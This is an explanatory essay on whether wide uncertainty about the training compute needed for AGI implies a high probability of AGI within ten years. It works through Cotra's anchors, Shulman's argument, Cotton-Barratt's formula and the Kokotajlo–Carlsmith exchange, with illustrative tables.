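# Whether Broad Uncertainty About Compute Requirements Implies a High Probability of Near-Term AGI

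## The question and the concepts it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but one well-established way of guessing starts from computation. Developers train modern AI systems by having computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a large body of data. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable systems. A forecaster can therefore predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take and when someone will be able to afford that much. The first estimate is the difficult one, because reasonable guesses differ by a factor of a trillion or more.

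Some forecasters argue that a person who has little idea how much computation AGI requires should think AGI soon quite likely, and would need special knowledge to think otherwise. They reason that AGI might take ten times the computation of today's largest training runs, a thousand times, or a billion times, and that nobody has good grounds for singling out one of these amounts. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every seventeen months. Ten more years at anything like this pace would take developers through a large part of the range of candidate amounts. If the true amount lies in that part, the forecasters conclude, AGI will arrive within those ten years. The researcher Carl Shulman has given a well-known version of this argument.

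Critics object that a forecaster who doesn't know when AGI will arrive should spread that uncertainty over dates rather than over compute requirements. Someone whose only opinion is that AGI will arrive in the next hundred years might give each decade an equal share of the probability. The coming decade then gets 10%, whether training runs grow fivefold a year or not at all. A starting distribution like this, spread over years regardless of growth in computation, is a calendar-time prior. The 2022 essay *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* contains something close to it. Its author had thought before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and found little reason in the leading computation-based forecast to narrow that range. The two camps can agree on every fact about chips and budgets and still disagree widely about the next ten years, because they spread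 their uncertainty over different quantities.

### Counting computation

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost ten years to train it.

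Forecasters compare amounts of compute in orders of magnitude because the amounts differ so widely. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six are a factor of a million. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before it, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's entire training a million times. Growth in training runs is measured in orders of magnitude per year, so fivefold annual growth is a rate of about 0.7.

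On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance. The step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP is as long as the step from 10³³ to 10³⁴, although the second adds ten billion times as many operations. A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude within a range the same probability, so each gets 5% if the range spans twenty orders of magnitude.

Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a system, and what to include is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts the final training run but not the experiments before it. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. The final run has two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The second is reinforcement learning, in which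 the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that worked.

Frontier compute is the training compute of the largest runs at a given date. As of late 2026, the largest known run is xAI's training of Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 1,700 times the training compute of GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

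Larger runs may well have taken place without their size becoming public. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses at about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. If some developer has already reached that level, the known record understates frontier compute by a factor of three, or half an order of magnitude. An error of that size in the starting point changes little when the range spans twenty orders of magnitude.

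### Better methods and a moving requirement

A raw count of FLOP leaves out how well developers use them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and backslashN notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Some of these models were nonetheless among the most capable in the world when they were released.

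Forecasters handle this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated year. In a hypothetical example from Nesov, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods that became available afterwards make each operation count three times as much. A developer using the new methods could then match Fable 5 with 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a third of the physical compute but the same effective compute, measured relative to the older methods.

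Gains of this sort are hard to measure from outside. One clue is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More computation and better methods both lower the loss, so the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model gains in the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

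The quantity at the centre of the whole dispute is the compute requirement: the least training compute that would produce AGI with the methods of a stated year. The year is part of the definition. Write R for the requirement with 2020 methods, C for frontier compute at some later date, and A for the gain from better algorithms between 2020 and that date. AGI comes within reach once

C × A ≥ R.

Dividing both sides by A gives the equivalent condition C ≥ R / A, in which physical compute has reached a requirement lowered by better methods. A forecaster can use either form, but raising the left side and lowering the right side for the same algorithmic improvements counts them twice.

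The gap between a run and R can differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether it is measured in physical or effective compute. If R were 10³⁵ FLOP, a figure invented for illustration, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall 8.3 orders of magnitude short in physical compute. If algorithms had also become a thousand times more efficient since 2020, the same run would amount to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute and fall 5.3 orders of magnitude short.

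### Cotra's distribution of 2020

The value of 10³⁵ comes from a forecast that started the modern debate. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated it for comment in 2020. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux". She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had built such a model, but biology had produced human intelligence, so she drew six comparisons from biology, which she called anchors.

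*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes how the report's anchors work. Under the lifetime anchor, training an AI takes as much computation as a human performs during childhood. The evolution anchor uses a far larger amount, the computation that evolution performed between the first organisms with neurons and the first humans, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three further anchors go by way of the neural network itself. Each begins with the computation that a human brain performs, makes an allowance for less efficient algorithms, and infers how many parameters a comparable network would have. Experimental results from machine learning then indicate how many data points a network of that size needs. The last step is to turn data points into FLOP, roughly like this:

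training compute = computation per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points.

The three anchors differ in the middle factor, the effective horizon. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its horizon is short and each data point takes little compute. A system that had to run a business for a month before getting feedback on its plan would have a long horizon, and each data point would take vastly more compute. The sixth anchor takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome and combines it with a long horizon.

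Cotra gave each of the six anchors a weight and merged them into one distribution. She made a small correction because the lifetime anchor put a good deal of probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used in training runs. The result gave non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay in reply to her report, puts the median at roughly 10³⁵ FLOP ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), which means she thought that amount was about as likely as not to be enough.

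| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | GPT-2, going by Transformer's comparison |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10²⁴ | Low end of Cotra's distribution, for 2020 methods |
| Under 10²⁶ | Most Claude models of 2026 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, the largest known run, as Epoch AI estimates it |
| 10³⁵ | Approximate median of Cotra's distribution |
| 10⁴¹ | Cotra's estimate for evolution |
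| 10⁵⁰ | High end of Cotra's distribution |

To illustrate the scale of 10³⁵ FLOP, the essay's author imagines that computers magically became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that OpenAI trained a model with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of GPT-3. That would be enough compute for a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters and as many data points, almost a million times as many of each as GPT-3. The author gave a 90% probability that some project in that world would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020, compared with the 50% implied by Cotra's median. He自 estimates that someone who says 80% where Cotra says 50% should expect transformative AI about ten years earlier than she did.

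To get dates, Cotra also had to forecast the progress of algorithms, the sums that companies or governments would be willing to spend, and the price of computation, which she expected to halve about every two and a half years. Her median date was about 2052. She had put most of her effort into the distribution over compute and called these other forecasts much more tentative. They were also single numbers with no spread. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects to this because accounting for uncertainty in them would widen the range of dates further. One reader replied that a wider range adds probability to the early dates as well as the late ones.

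Few people now defend the draft's exact numbers, but its structure gave later forecasters a common framework. An early reader remarked under Cotra's announcement that someone who believed data, not computation, was the bottleneck could still use the framework by moving probability towards much larger amounts of compute. The argument from broad uncertainty keeps this structure and drops most of the biology. Its only premises are a wide distribution over the compute requirement and a fast-growing supply of compute.

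### Which event, and how soon

Cotra's forecast was about transformative AI rather than AGI. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so it is defined by its effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. The two could arrive years apart. A system able to do nearly all cognitive work might not transform anything until factories, laws and habits had adapted, and a set of narrower systems might transform the economy while still failing at many things people do. Writers choose their threshold according to what worries or interests them. The "+12 OOMs" essay, for example, focuses on the point after which people can no longer change the course of events, and predicts that it will come within a few years of transformative AI.

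Cotra's date of 2052 is when she expects training a transformative model to become affordable, but someone would still have to train it. A probability for one of these events cannot simply be used as the probability of another, and a forecast is hard to use unless its threshold is stated.

Some forecasts give the probability that AGI will have arrived by a certain date. Others give an annual probability, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The second can be calculated from the first. For example, a forecaster who puts 20% on AGI by the end of 2030 and 28% on AGI by the end of 2031 puts 8% on it arriving during 2031. The forecaster also puts 80% on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2030, so the annual probability for 2031 is 8/80, or 10%.

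"Near-term" has no settled meaning either. Some writers use it for the next two or three years and others for a generation. The claim at issue concerns the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036.

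## How a spread over compute becomes a probability per year

Carl Shulman made his version of the argument in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Patel suggested that AI might stay too unreliable to speed up its own development and asked why anyone should expect otherwise. Shulman replied that the resources going into AI were growing several times faster than they had for most of the field's history.

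### Shulman's argument

Shulman began with historical data from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. He recalled that the data covered over 20 orders of magnitude, "maybe like 24", with slightly more than half of the growth before 2010. Before then, researchers spent roughly the same on experiments each year, and their compute grew because chips got cheaper. After 2010, compute grew about four times as fast.

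The published figures support his split and speed-up but give a lower total. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted rises from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, a gain of 9.8 orders of magnitude in 58 years. Their trend for the largest models ends at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022, which adds 9.6 orders in twelve years and brings the total to 19.4. The doubling time fell from 21.3 months to 5.7, making growth 3.7 times faster. Grok 4 has since added 2.8 orders, so training compute has grown by 12.4 orders since 2010, more than in the whole period before it.

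Shulman then considered how much compute AGI could plausibly take. At the low end, he ruled out the amounts available in the early days of AI, which he compared to a fruit fly existing for a minute. He acknowledged that computers far outperform brains at some tasks. For example, a calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a human brain's compute, and nobody could rewire an ant's brain to do the same. But he doubted that engineers could outdo biology at general intelligence by so much that a small fraction of an insect brain's compute would be enough.

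Shulman's upper limit was brute-force evolution, which means simulating natural selection on a computer until it produces something intelligent. He found it very implausible that engineers couldn't improve on this, because natural selection is so wasteful. The same fatal mutations keep recurring. Natural selection also favours every trait that keeps an animal alive, while engineers can select for intelligence the whole time. And each generation passes on only a little DNA, so what an animal's brain learned during its life is lost. By contrast, gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors, adjusts all the parameters accordingly and keeps the result.

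Shulman had no strong opinion between these limits. He told Patel that in the 2000s he would have held "a pretty uniformish prior" (starting distribution), with weight on 10²⁵ operations, on 10³⁰, on 10³⁵ and so on. He would also have lowered the probability of AGI in the following five or ten years, because nothing in 2005 suggested that AGI was close.

Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the orders of magnitude that remained below brute-force evolution, in ten years or a little more. A prior spread evenly over those orders puts half of its probability on the first half, so he had to put roughly half of his credence on AGI arriving during this scale-up. This was conditional on people ever building AGI, which he thought likely. He added that the rapid progress of language models supported the conclusion, but the argument from ignorance doesn't depend on that evidence.

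His figure of ten years had some basis in the growth rates he gave earlier in the interview. He had said that hardware efficiency was doubling about every two years, budgets about every six months and algorithmic efficiency in less than a year. Together these come to at least three and a half doublings a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude of effective compute.

Laid out in full, the argument has six premises:

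1. AGI is possible, and some amount of compute in the range would produce it.
2. Compute is the bottleneck, so developers who can afford a large enough run will build AGI without a long delay.
3. The compute requirement lies above the amounts that developers have already tried and below the cost of brute-force evolution.
4. Each order of magnitude in between is about equally likely to contain it.
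5. The failures so far show that the amounts tried were too small, and nothing more.
6. Frontier compute will cross about half of the remaining range in a decade or so.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same view a year later. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that he used to doubt short timelines because assigning so much probability to the present decade looked like the classic mistake of thinking one's own time special. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than years. Moore's law at its best brought 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, and he expected the 2020s to bring more than ten, with much slower growth after the early 2030s. He thought the single most likely year for AGI was late in this decade or soon after. His conclusion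 was more modest than Shulman's in that he left the median open, because it depends on how hard AGI turns out to be.

### Turning orders of magnitude into years

Suppose someone is looking for an unmarked house that is equally likely to be on any mile of a long road. They are much more likely to reach it in the next minute by car than on foot, even though they know no more about where it is. In Shulman's argument, the miles are orders of magnitude of compute and the speed is the growth rate of compute.

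To put this in symbols, let g be the probability per order of magnitude at the level that frontier compute has reached, and let r be the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Then

probability per year = g × r.

If a forecaster assigns a 7% probability to AGI arriving within the next order of magnitude of compute, and expects compute to grow by half an order of magnitude in the coming year, the probability of AGI arriving that year is 3.5%. If compute grew twice as fast, the probability would be 7%. This rule holds for a distribution of any shape, but g, the probability per order of magnitude, generally changes as compute grows.

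An even spread makes g the same everywhere. If W orders of magnitude remain, each gets a share of 1/W, and in T years frontier compute crosses rT of them. Some probability should also go to the possibility that no amount in the range is enough, perhaps because AGI needs an idea that nobody has had. Call that probability q. The chance of AGI within T years is then

P = (1 − q) × rT / W,

as long as rT is no larger than W.

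Owen Cotton-Barratt had already derived this for hard problems in general, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Machine superintelligence was one of his examples, next to fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics. He assumed that a problem has a fixed difficulty, so that people solve it completely once they have spent that much and not at all before. If the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

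log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Let x be frontier compute today, y the top of the range and z frontier compute T years from now, and this becomes rT/W.

Cotton-Barratt argued that someone who can't name even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty will have a wide, fairly smooth probability curve, which a flat line approximates well enough to be useful. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggested that no tenfold range of difficulty should get more than 30% of the probability. In his example, the flat line was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. That may be accurate enough for setting research priorities, but it is a large error when judging whether AGI is likely within ten years, because it would turn 36% into 18% or 72%.

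He also said that the flat line fails when people know one slow, repetitive way to solve a problem and are unsure only whether a quicker way exists. Their probability should then spike at the amount of compute the slow method needs. Brute-force evolution is arguably such a method. Someone who gives 20% to the idea that nothing requiring much less compute will work has to put that 20% at the top of the range, which leaves only 80% to spread over everything below.

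### Some worked examples

Suppose frontier compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or five in ten years, and the range extends 14 orders above today's largest run. That is roughly the distance from Grok 4 to Cotra's figure for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP. If some amount in the range is sure to be enough, the chance of AGI within the decade is 5/14, or 36%.

The table varies the inputs. These are illustrations of the arithmetic, and none of them is a forecast.

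| Growth rate (r) | Orders of magnitude left (W) | Chance that nothing in the range suffices (q) | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 14 | 0 | 71% |

A width of 8 puts the top of the range near 10³⁵ FLOP, the median of Cotra's distribution, and a width of 25 puts it slightly beyond her highest amounts. The rate of 0.7 is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute since 2020. Ten years of growth at that rate would give almost exactly Shulman's "half". The rate of 1.0 comes from *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which multiplies the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms to get about tenfold growth in effective compute a year. How long such rates can last is a separate dispute.

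The simplest way to measure the growth rate r and the width W in the same kind of compute is to define the requirement by 2026 methods, so that physical and effective compute are equal today. W is then the distance from the current frontier to the top of the range, and r includes future gains from better algorithms. Under this definition, a rate of 0.5 is cautious, since it is half the estimate in *From AGI to ASI*.

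An error in the starting point changes the probability little, even with only 14 orders of magnitude left. One commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated how much compute the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos, might have taken. About 300 megawatts can run some 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Starting from that figure instead of Grok 4's reduces the distance to 10⁴¹ FLOP from 14.3 orders of magnitude to 13.9 and raises the probability from 35% to 36%.

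The lower limit, such as Shulman's fruit fly, has almost no effect on forecasts for the 2030s, though it helps to explain why nobody built AGI in the 1950s. Once developers have used some amount of compute without getting AGI, a forecaster cuts that part off the distribution and scales up the rest until it adds to 100%. Two people who began with very different lower limits therefore end up with the same even spread above today's frontier.

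The floor of the range has a small effect through q, the probability that nothing in the range would work. Suppose a forecaster began with a range of 21 orders of magnitude, set q at 10%, and spread the other 90% evenly across the range. Developers have crossed seven of those orders without success. The remaining 14 hold 60% of the original probability, so q is now 10% out of 70%, or 14%. If the floor had been lower and the range 28 orders wide, developers would have failed across 14 orders, and q would now be 18%. Cotton-Barratt thought this kind of updating was hardly worth the trouble in practice. He preferred to estimate the present probability that a problem is solvable and multiply by that.

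The calculation can also easily include Shulman's 2005 adjustment. Someone who sees no sign that AGI is imminent might halve the weight on the next two orders of magnitude and leave the other 12 unchanged. The next five orders then hold 4/13 of the total weight, so the probability of AGI within the decade falls from 36% to 31%.

The formula also gives an annual probability. With 14 orders left and growth of 0.5 a year, the chance of AGI in the first year is 3.6%. If AGI hasn't arrived after ten years, nine orders remain and the annual probability is 5.6%. It rises because the range is finite and each year without AGI rules out part of it. If q, the probability that nothing in the range will work, starts at 30%, the annual probability rises less, from 2.5% to 3.3%, because each year without AGI also increases q, which reaches 40% after ten years. At the 0.2 orders a year that Sevilla and colleagues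 found for the decades before 2010, the chance in the first year would have been 1.4% rather than 3.6%. Shulman meant this kind of difference when he called the present a period with an elevated chance of AI per year.

A forecaster who doesn't want to name a ceiling can use a Pareto distribution, which has none. Cotton-Barratt mentions this distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of AGI. Under it, each further order of magnitude of compute has the same chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. If the median requirement is seven orders away, as it is for an even spread over 14, the next five orders have a 39% chance of being enough, close to the 36% from the even spread. The annual probability stays at 4.8% for as long as compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. But the forecaster still has to choose a median, which is no easier than choosing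 a ceiling.

Aschenbrenner's narrower conclusion depends on neither. If the spread is even, the most likely years for AGI are those in which compute grows fastest, wherever the range ends. But AGI could still be unlikely in those years. If 50 orders of magnitude remain, a decade that covers ten of them has only a 20% chance of bringing AGI, even if it is the most likely decade.

### Breadth on its own

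Greater uncertainty about the upper end of the range makes near-term AGI less likely, a point that people who summarise the argument often get wrong. In the examples, as the width of the range increases from 8 to 14 to 25, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 62% to 36% to 20%.

Ignorance seems to favour AGI soon because it is being compared with confidence that the compute requirement is far away. A bell curve shows this better than a flat line because its width can change while its centre stays fixed. In the illustration below, the curve is centred eight orders of magnitude above today's frontier, and the part below the frontier is cut off because those amounts of compute have already been tried without producing AGI. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. Before the cut, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre.

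| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance that the requirement lies within the next 5 | Median distance after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 8 |
| 4 | 21% | 8 |
| 8 | 23% | 10 |
| 16 | 17% | 14 |

With a standard deviation of 2, the forecaster is fairly sure that AGI takes between 6 and 10 more orders of magnitude of compute, and five are very unlikely to be enough. Doubling the standard deviation triples the chance that five are enough, because some of the probability around the centre moves below that point. The chance peaks at about 24% when the standard deviation is around 6, and further widening lowers it towards zero. Probability can spread upwards without limit but can't spread below today's frontier, so a very wide curve puts most of its weight on enormous amounts of compute. The median also rises as the curve widens, from 8 orders to 14.

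For anyone who already expects AGI soon, a wider spread only lowers the probability of near-term AGI. If the centre is three orders of magnitude above the frontier, the same four widths give 83%, 60%, 38% and 22%.

Uncertainty about the ceiling itself has a different effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the range of 8 orders of magnitude and the range of 25 are equally plausible. The forecaster should average the probabilities from the two ranges, 62% and 20%, which gives 41%. Using the midpoint of 16.5 orders would give only 30%. The first figure is higher because the next eight orders of magnitude get probability from both ranges, while the higher ones get it only from the wider range.

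### Barnett's critique of Cotra

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett asked for ranges in place of Cotra's single numbers. He also thought her number for the price of computation was too optimistic. With both changes, he wrote, the distribution became more uncertain and moved further into the future.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years for the next fifty years. Barnett expected it to keep halving every three to four years, as it had in the previous decade, or to fall even more slowly. Chip designers had lost an old source of easy speed gains, and the growth of supercomputers had also slowed. Cotra knew about the slower recent trend, but gave weight to the faster one because it had lasted much longer and because an adviser had told her that Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 was a large improvement on its predecessor.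 Barnett found both reasons weak, and thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

Compute per dollar grows by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year if the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and by 0.086 if it halves every 3.5 years. Over thirty years, the difference is about one order of magnitude. The slower growth would delay AGI even for a forecaster who was certain of every number, so this delay does not come from the breadth of the distribution. Varying only the growth of compute over the period shows how much each change matters. The bell curve stays centred eight orders of magnitude away, with a standard deviation of 4. These numbers are again invented.

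| Growth over the period | Best guess of 5 orders | Best guess of 4 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 21% | 14% |
| Equally likely to be 2 orders more or 2 fewer | 24% | 17% |

Assuming slower growth in compute lowers the probability from 21% to 14%. Adding uncertainty about the growth rate raises it to 17%, because a decade of fast growth would carry compute into a range where the probability density is high, while a slow decade would lose only ranges where it is low. The resulting forecast is wider and later than the original, with all of the delay due to slower growth.

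The reader who objected that a wider range also adds early dates was therefore right about a distribution like Cotra's, in which the near future lies in the lower tail. With an even spread, uncertainty about the growth rate doesn't change the probability for the next ten years. If compute is equally likely to grow by 0.3 or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and 14 remain, the two probabilities are 21% and 50%, which average to the same 36% that a steady 0.5 gives. Over 25 years, however, the uncertainty lowers the probability from 89% to 77%, because in the slow case nearly half of the range is still ahead. Barnett therefore had a point about the late dates under either distribution.

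Price trends over the last few years count against his view. The same reader suspected that chips specialised for AI would improve faster than computing in general. Epoch AI reports that the performance AI developers get per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, faster than even Cotra assumed. But three years of data can't settle a fifty-year forecast, especially when the gains were uneven. Prices barely improved until the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

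Barnett later published a compute-based forecast. A commenter on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI* read it as placing the median for transformative AI about five jumps away, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or roughly ten orders of magnitude in total. The commenter's own guess at the most likely distance was four orders of magnitude. Suppose each forecast is a bell curve centred on its figure, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. Five more orders of magnitude would then give a 10% chance of transformative AI under the forecast attributed to Barnett and a 52% chance under the commenter's, although both forecasters would be equally uncertain.

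## Whether the probability can lie mostly beyond the next few orders of magnitude

A forecaster can accept all of this arithmetic and still think AGI is unlikely within ten years, by putting most of the probability on amounts of compute that nobody will reach by then. It is harder to settle whether someone who knows very little about the compute requirement is justified in doing that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2021 that most people should not put the bulk of their probability beyond the next few orders of magnitude of compute. His first step, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, was that a trillion times the compute of 2020's large training runs would very probably have been enough for transformative AI. His second, developed mostly in discussions of the essay, was that anyone who accepts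 the first must also give substantial probability to the claim that a million times the compute would have been enough.

He counted from about 10²³ FLOP and assumed the methods of 2020. On that scale +6 means 10²⁹ FLOP and +12 means 10³⁵ FLOP.

### Five projects for 10³⁵ FLOP

Kokotajlo gave his imaginary computers a trillion times the speed, memory and bandwidth of real ones. He then described five projects that researchers might try with them.

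He called the first OmegaStar. It is a giant version of AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A network seven orders of magnitude larger would be about the size of a human brain, and Kokotajlo estimated that it would reach AlphaStar's level with at most 10³⁰ FLOP. Training it as much on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online shop would use about 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the budget. The rest could be used to train it on predicting text and video and on conversations with billions of people.

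The second project starts from the language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, which he called GPT-7. Programmers would chain together many calls to the model, so that one call splits a task into parts, others do the parts and another combines the results. They would build 50,000 of these arrangements, run each for 100 million calls, copy the best with variations, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

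In the third, Crystal Nights, researchers rerun evolution in a simulated world. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the researchers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo found that plausible. They could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, reduce how much food big brains require, and put food in boxes that open only when an animal solves a puzzle.

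The other two are more speculative. Skunkworks is automated engineering. It tests a thousand variants of each design over a thousand generations, in simulations that use a million times more compute than today's. Neuromorph begins with a scan of a human brain. Researchers fill in whatever the scan misses with plausible guesses and run the result for a simulated year, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute budget would allow 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains.

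Kokotajlo himself gave a 99% probability that something transformative would come out of this. He lowered the figure to 90% to allow for other people's disagreement and for things he hadn't thought of. He could imagine all five failing only if intelligence depends on some special structure so rare that even Crystal Nights wouldn't find it.

Most of the five projects assume that very large networks become generally intelligent given enough training and selection. If that is false, several fail together, so total failure is more likely than the number of projects suggests. If each had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time if their chances were independent, but less often if they share this assumption.

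### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, allowed for this when he tried the exercise. Kokotajlo had reviewed his report on the risk of AI systems seeking power and pressed him on timelines. Carlsmith's threshold was an AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, makes plans and has an accurate picture of the world. He warned that he was making up the numbers as he went.

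He gave 35% to the possibility that scaling up and fine-tuning something like GPT-7 would be enough. If it wasn't, he thought there was a 40% chance that OmegaStar's longer training, or selection resembling evolution, would work instead. If that failed too, he gave 10% to everything else. Altogether,

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.10 ≈ 0.65.

The last conditional probability is so low because the earlier failures would be evidence too. If 10³⁵ FLOP of language modelling and game playing failed to produce general intelligence, reaching it through compute at all would seem less likely. Carlsmith gave little credit to Neuromorph for a similar reason. He expected the brain scans of 2020 to add nothing useful to ordinary neural networks, so Neuromorph would succeed only if those networks did.

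He also suspected that much of the essay's force came from the size of a trillion, and he wanted to see how the method would have done in earlier decades. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion felt like nothing to him, which was why he had described concrete projects. His real argument was that AI systems had improved steadily with scale and had picked up new abilities on the way, such as learning a task from a few examples. Extending those trends by twelve orders of magnitude gave him something transformative. He admitted that he had never spelled this argument out to his own satisfaction. The 90% depends on it, so a reader who doubts that the trends extend that far has no strong reason to accept the figure.

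Carlsmith gave a 25% probability that 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough. He combined this with Kokotajlo's assumptions about the growth of compute, subtracted a little for work that would take years regardless of compute, and got about 20% by 2030. Kokotajlo's figure was 50%, and he thought the difference hardly mattered for deciding what to do. Carlsmith thought it could matter a great deal.

### The argument against a late peak

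The two men disagreed less about the probability at +12 than about how to spread it below that point. Suppose someone puts 80% of the probability at or below +12 but only 20% at or below +6. The first six orders of magnitude then average a little over 3% each, and the next six average 10%. Only 20% is left for everything beyond +12, so the curve has to fall soon after it rises. Kokotajlo drew such a curve and thought it looked silly. It gives +11 much more probability than +13, although both are outlandish amounts of compute and nobody knows much about what either would do. He called such distributions "spikey".

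Carlsmith at first thought Kokotajlo was making a much stronger claim, that at least half of the probability below +12 must lie below +6. That would follow if the distribution were log-uniform over those twelve orders of magnitude, but a person can reject a sharp peak near +12 without accepting this stronger claim. After Kokotajlo sent him some drawings, Carlsmith accepted roughly the intended claim for someone who gives 80% to +12. Kokotajlo agreed that it has much less force for someone who gives 55%, because with 45% of the probability above +12, the curve can rise slowly through the whole range without ever having to turn down sharply.

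Bell curves can be used to estimate how much each of them could justifiably claim. Each curve in the table below is cut off at 10²³ FLOP and positioned so that its cumulative probability at +12 orders of magnitude equals the total at the top of its column. The entries give the resulting cumulative probability at +6.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 80% by +12 | 65% by +12 | 50% by +12 |
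|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 6 | 39% | 24% | 15% |

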